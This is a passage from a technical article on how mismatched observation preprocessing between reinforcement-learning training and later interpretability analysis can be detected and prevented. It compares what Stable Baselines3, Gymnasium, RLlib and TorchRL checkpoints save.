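Training code often computes these probabilities and then discards them. In Stable Baselines3, PPO keeps recent observations and the log-probabilities of the chosen actions in a rollout buffer, but the library's save function leaves the buffer out. Even if saved, the buffer would be an imperfect reference, because its probabilities come from the weights before the latest update. Algorithms that reuse old observations keep them in a replay buffer, which users can save with a separate command. According to Stable Baselines3's examples, this file can reach several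 gigabytes for images, but a small part is still worth keeping because it contains real training data.

### Comparing ranges, means and spreads

If the analyst can't recreate the training states, the next option is to compare distributions. For the inputs, the analyst can compare the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of each feature or stack slot. For the first layer, the share of states in which each unit is active is especially useful. In the example from the section on normalization, a unit that should be active in 31% of states is active in 48% without normalization. This difference would stand out in a sample of 1,000 independent states, where the sampling error is only about 3 percentage points. However, consecutive frames are very similar, so 1,000 frames from one episode carry far less information than 1,000 independent states.

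A researcher who has several training episodes can split them into two groups and compare the groups' observation statistics to see how much they normally vary. The analysis data passes the check if its statistics differ from those of the training data by no more than that.

Checking that normalized inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 is unreliable, because this test can fail correct pipelines and pass wrong ones. The section on normalization gives the example of a robot that sped up halfway through training. Normalizing the trained robot's inputs with the correct statistics gives a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, while using statistics estimated from the trained robot alone gives exactly 0 and 1.

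Reversing the frame stack is hard to detect this way, because all four slots have almost the same distribution. The first-layer activations may shift because the network has different weights for each slot, but the shift would be small because most of the screen doesn't move between frames. A velocity probe fitted on training activations would be a better check.

*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that monitors a training run and warns the user about observations outside the range from −10 to 10. The warning is a sensible reminder to normalize, but it can't verify a rebuilt pipeline. VecNormalize clips its output to that range by default, so the output passes however wrong the statistics are. The check also passes pixels that the analyst has scaled twice, and it flags the 8-bit images that are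 the correct input for a Stable Baselines3 policy.

### Comparing returns

The most common check is to let the policy play and see whether it scores as well as it did in training. This requires no log beyond the training score, but returns vary a lot between episodes. If the standard deviation is $\sigma$, the 95% interval around the mean of $n$ episodes is approximately

$$\bar R \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

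Suppose a policy averaged 400 in training with a standard deviation of 100, and a pipeline error lowers its true average by 10%, to 360. The table shows how often the interval would exclude 400 and so reveal the drop.

| Episodes | 95% interval | Chance of detecting the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±62 | 24% |
| 50 | ±28 | 81% |
| 100 | ±20 | 98% |

With ten episodes, the number that Stable Baselines3 uses in its evaluation examples, an analyst would miss the error three times out of four. The table's estimates are also optimistic, because they assume that the analyst knows the training mean and standard deviation exactly. If the training mean also comes from only ten episodes, the interval for the difference between the two means is ±88.

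A Stable Baselines3 checkpoint usually contains a better baseline. Its save function excludes some of the model's attributes but keeps the record of recent episodes, which covers up to 100 episodes by default. The analyst still has to allow for differences between training and testing. In training, the policy usually samples its actions, and the weights change from one episode to the next. Wrappers can also alter the rewards or end an episode when the agent loses a life, so the training returns may not be full game scores.

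Even a perfectly measured return can fail to reveal a mismatch. A Pong agent that wins every game 21 to 0 can get somewhat worse and still win 21 to 0. A policy may also reach the same score with different information. For example, if the ball's speed is missing from the input, the policy might still hit most shots back by following the ball's position. An analyst would then see how the policy plays without the ball's speed and could conclude that the policy never used it.

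A large drop in returns is good evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause, as the Walker2d case showed. Returns are useful as a quick first check, but the other checks are still worth running even when returns look normal.

### What current libraries save

*Gymnasium* (2024), the paper describing the library, says that a lack of standard implementations makes it hard for researchers to compare and build on each other's work. The library's environment specification partly addresses this. According to the Farama Foundation's source code, it records the environment's name and options, the time limit, and the name and arguments of each wrapper. A user can save the specification as a JSON file and later recreate the wrapped environment from it.

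The specification has no field for normalization statistics or package versions. It stores the location of each wrapper's code instead of the code itself, so if someone later edits the wrapper, the same file builds a different pipeline. It also can't store functions, so it can't record a pipeline that crops the screen with a short custom function.

Recreating an environment from its specification fails with an error if one of its wrappers doesn't record its arguments. Monitor, which Stable Baselines3 adds by default to log returns, is one such wrapper. Emptying the specification's list of wrappers avoids the error but also removes any wrappers that process observations. If the observation shapes still match, this mismatch doesn't cause an error. Removing only the Monitor entry is safer.

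Stable Baselines3 checkpoints do not include the environment or the normalization wrapper, but setting `print_system_info=True` when loading a model lets a user compare the saved software versions with the current ones.

RLlib, the reinforcement learning library in the Ray computing framework, processes observations and actions with components called connectors. Ray's *Checkpointing* shows that a full checkpoint includes the connectors' state, the Ray version and the exact revision of Ray's code. But wrappers inside a custom environment depend on the user's script. One example in the documentation trains on an environment called "multi-pendulum", a name that a script must register before RLlib can use it.

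The documentation also explains how to load the network alone, and its example passes an observation directly to the network. This is fine if the connectors left observations unchanged in training. Otherwise, the network receives the wrong input, and several forum posts suggest that users run into this problem:

- In *Get_policy error when get an action from restored trained model*, a user called Mike2 had inaccurate action predictions after restoring a checkpoint and traced the problem to normalization. Mike2 then wrote a separate scaler for the observations.
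- The user who started *Inference with a trained model* got good results from the library's own evaluation but random behaviour when calling the network directly with hand-written preprocessing. The preprocessing is an obvious suspect, but the post doesn't establish the cause.
- In *How can I deploy my reinforcement learning model trained with tune*, the network alone earned much less reward than in training. Running episodes through the restored checkpoint's own sampling component, which includes the connectors, fixed this. The user suspected the connectors that process actions, so the observations may have been correct all along.

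In *Applying MeanStdFilter before forward inference*, a user also asked for a way to apply the stored means and standard deviations before calling the network. In *Meanstd filter weights storage*, another user asked whether the network contained them.

PyTorch's *Checkpointing* describes a similar choice in TorchRL. If the user registers the collector (the component that runs the policy in its environment), the checkpoint includes the statistics and stored frames of the environment's processing steps, which a checkpoint of the policy alone leaves out. In both cases, the user has to rebuild the steps in code before loading their state, and the checkpoint never includes the simulator. TorchRL records the versions of three packages and warns the user if they have changed.

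| Saved item | Wrapper settings | Normalization statistics | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium specification | yes, if the wrappers record them | no | environment only |
| Stable Baselines3 checkpoint | no | in a separate file | library and system |
| RLlib, full checkpoint | connectors | yes, if in a connector | Ray |
| RLlib, network alone | no | no | Ray |
| TorchRL, with the collector | rebuilt by the user | yes | TorchRL, TensorDict, PyTorch |

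### Recording the whole pipeline

None of these files is a complete record, so researchers have to add the missing parts. Each checkpoint needs its own copy of the normalization statistics and an ordered list of wrappers with all their settings, including those left at their defaults. It also needs the versions of the emulator and the image library, since both directly affect the frames. Recording the exact revision of the training code lets an analyst look up anything the list omits.

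A description of the observation layout is useful because shape checks miss many mismatches. For a frame stack, it should give the order of the axes, frames and colour channels, and the padding rule. For a robot, it should list the features in order with their units. If a new version of a simulator swaps two joint speeds, the description changes even though the array's shape does not.

The training script can save a hash of this description, a short code that changes if any part of the text changes. The analysis script then computes the hash of its own description and stops with an error if the two differ. The training script should also save the description itself, because a hash doesn't show what changed.

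Matching descriptions don't prove that the code follows them. A stronger check passes a few fixed raw frames through the pipeline and hashes the resulting 8-bit arrays. This runs the element-by-element test automatically every time someone loads the checkpoint. A new version of the image library could change one pixel by one grey level and cause a false alarm, so the researcher should keep the arrays as well as the hashes to let the analyst see whether the difference is trivial.

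Moving normalization into the network removes the need for a separate statistics file. The simplest way is to add a first layer that subtracts the means, divides by the standard deviations and clips the result. Another option is to adjust the weights and biases of the existing first layer, but this can't reproduce the clipping, which matters for features that barely varied in training. With either method, the researcher must remove the old wrapper, or the pipeline will normalize every observation twice. An analyst who starts from a later layer skips the new one and can still get the wrong activations.

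If the statistics stay in a wrapper, the analyst should freeze them, then check that they stay frozen by normalizing the same saved observation at the start and end of the analysis. The two results should be identical.

### Old checkpoints and published findings

Many existing checkpoints have no such record, but they may contain useful clues. Stable Baselines3 normally saves the latest training observations in the checkpoint, because they aren't on its list of exclusions. The checkpoint of a model trained on eight copies of Pong should contain eight observations, each a stack of four processed frames.

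These frames show whether the pipeline cropped the score, how far the ball moves between slots, and whether the background grey is 87, the correct value, or 64, which results from swapping red and blue. The analyst has to load the model without an environment to see them, because attaching one deletes the saved observations by default.

For robot policies, the file may also hold an unnormalized observation. The Stable Baselines3 code stores one only if the run used VecNormalize, so its presence means that the policy needs normalization statistics.

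The analyst then lists the pipelines that remain plausible. Five unknown settings with two options each give 32 combinations, but testing the best guess and then changing one setting at a time takes only six runs. This misses errors that matter only in combination, so it's worth testing all 32 if each run takes little compute.

Comparing returns can rule out some candidate pipelines. Suppose the policy averaged 400 in training, and it averages 398, 391 and 240 with three candidates over 100 episodes each, with a standard deviation of 100 across episodes. The third pipeline is almost certainly wrong. The difference of 7 between the first two is within the margin of error of about ±28, so the returns don't rule out either one.

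Probe accuracy is a poor way to choose between the remaining pipelines, because probes can be just as accurate on wrong inputs. Choosing the pipeline that gives the clearest attribution map or the largest patching effect is worse, since it favours whatever result the analyst hoped to find.

If the training pipeline was not recorded, the analyst should rerun the main result under every pipeline that has not been ruled out and report all the outcomes. If the result holds under all of them, the missing record matters much less, although the true pipeline may not be among them. If it holds under only some, the finding depends on an unrecorded setting, which the paper should name.

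Readers of a published paper often can't rerun its experiments, but they can check whether it gives the environment's full name, the frame skip, the stacking rule and the source of any normalization statistics, and whether the policy scored as well in the analysis as in training. A claim that a Pong network does or doesn't represent the ball's velocity deserves more caution if the paper doesn't describe how the frames were stacked, because a reversed stack might invalidate it. A claim that the network represents the height of its own paddle would probably survive a reversed stack, since the paddle often moves little within four frames.

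### How common the error is

No one knows how common mismatched pipelines are in interpretability research. Software researchers have catalogued faults in reinforcement learning programs, but their methods would miss most mismatches.

Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021), in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, examined 761 forum posts and issue reports and identified 27 faults of 11 types. They combined these with an existing taxonomy of deep learning faults, but removed its categories for training data, including preprocessing, because a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data and so has no training dataset in the traditional sense. However, the agent's observations still go through preprocessing. One of the 19 practitioners they surveyed suggested adding the fault of storing the environment's state with the wrong data type, which the researchers classed as a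 general coding problem.

Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) included more of the pipeline in a later taxonomy, published in *μPRL*. They analysed 2,787 posts and other items and listed 48 types of fault, including missing observation normalization, unsuitable frame skips and poorly scaled features, but they treated these as choices that make training less effective. Their category for faults after training covers only whether the agent chooses its actions deterministically or at random. They also designed 15 artificial faults for testing software. One removes observation normalization, but they didn't implement it, and it would have applied to a newly trained agent rather than an existing policy.

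Bouchoucha and colleagues tested RLExplorer on 12 faults from 11 forum posts, and it correctly diagnosed 10. All 12 were mistakes in how the agent learned, such as too little exploration, so this success rate doesn't apply to mismatches between training and analysis.

These studies also depend on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. Nikanjam and colleagues, for example, used only closed issues and questions with an accepted answer. An analyst whose wrong inputs produce a convincing heat map has no reason to ask for help. Counting errata and retractions would have the same bias, and would give at best a minimum number of mismatches.

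Papers that publish both their training code and their analysis code could provide a better estimate of how common mismatches are. Someone could pass the same raw frames through each paper's two pipelines and count how often the resulting arrays differ, then rerun the main result of each affected paper with the correct inputs.
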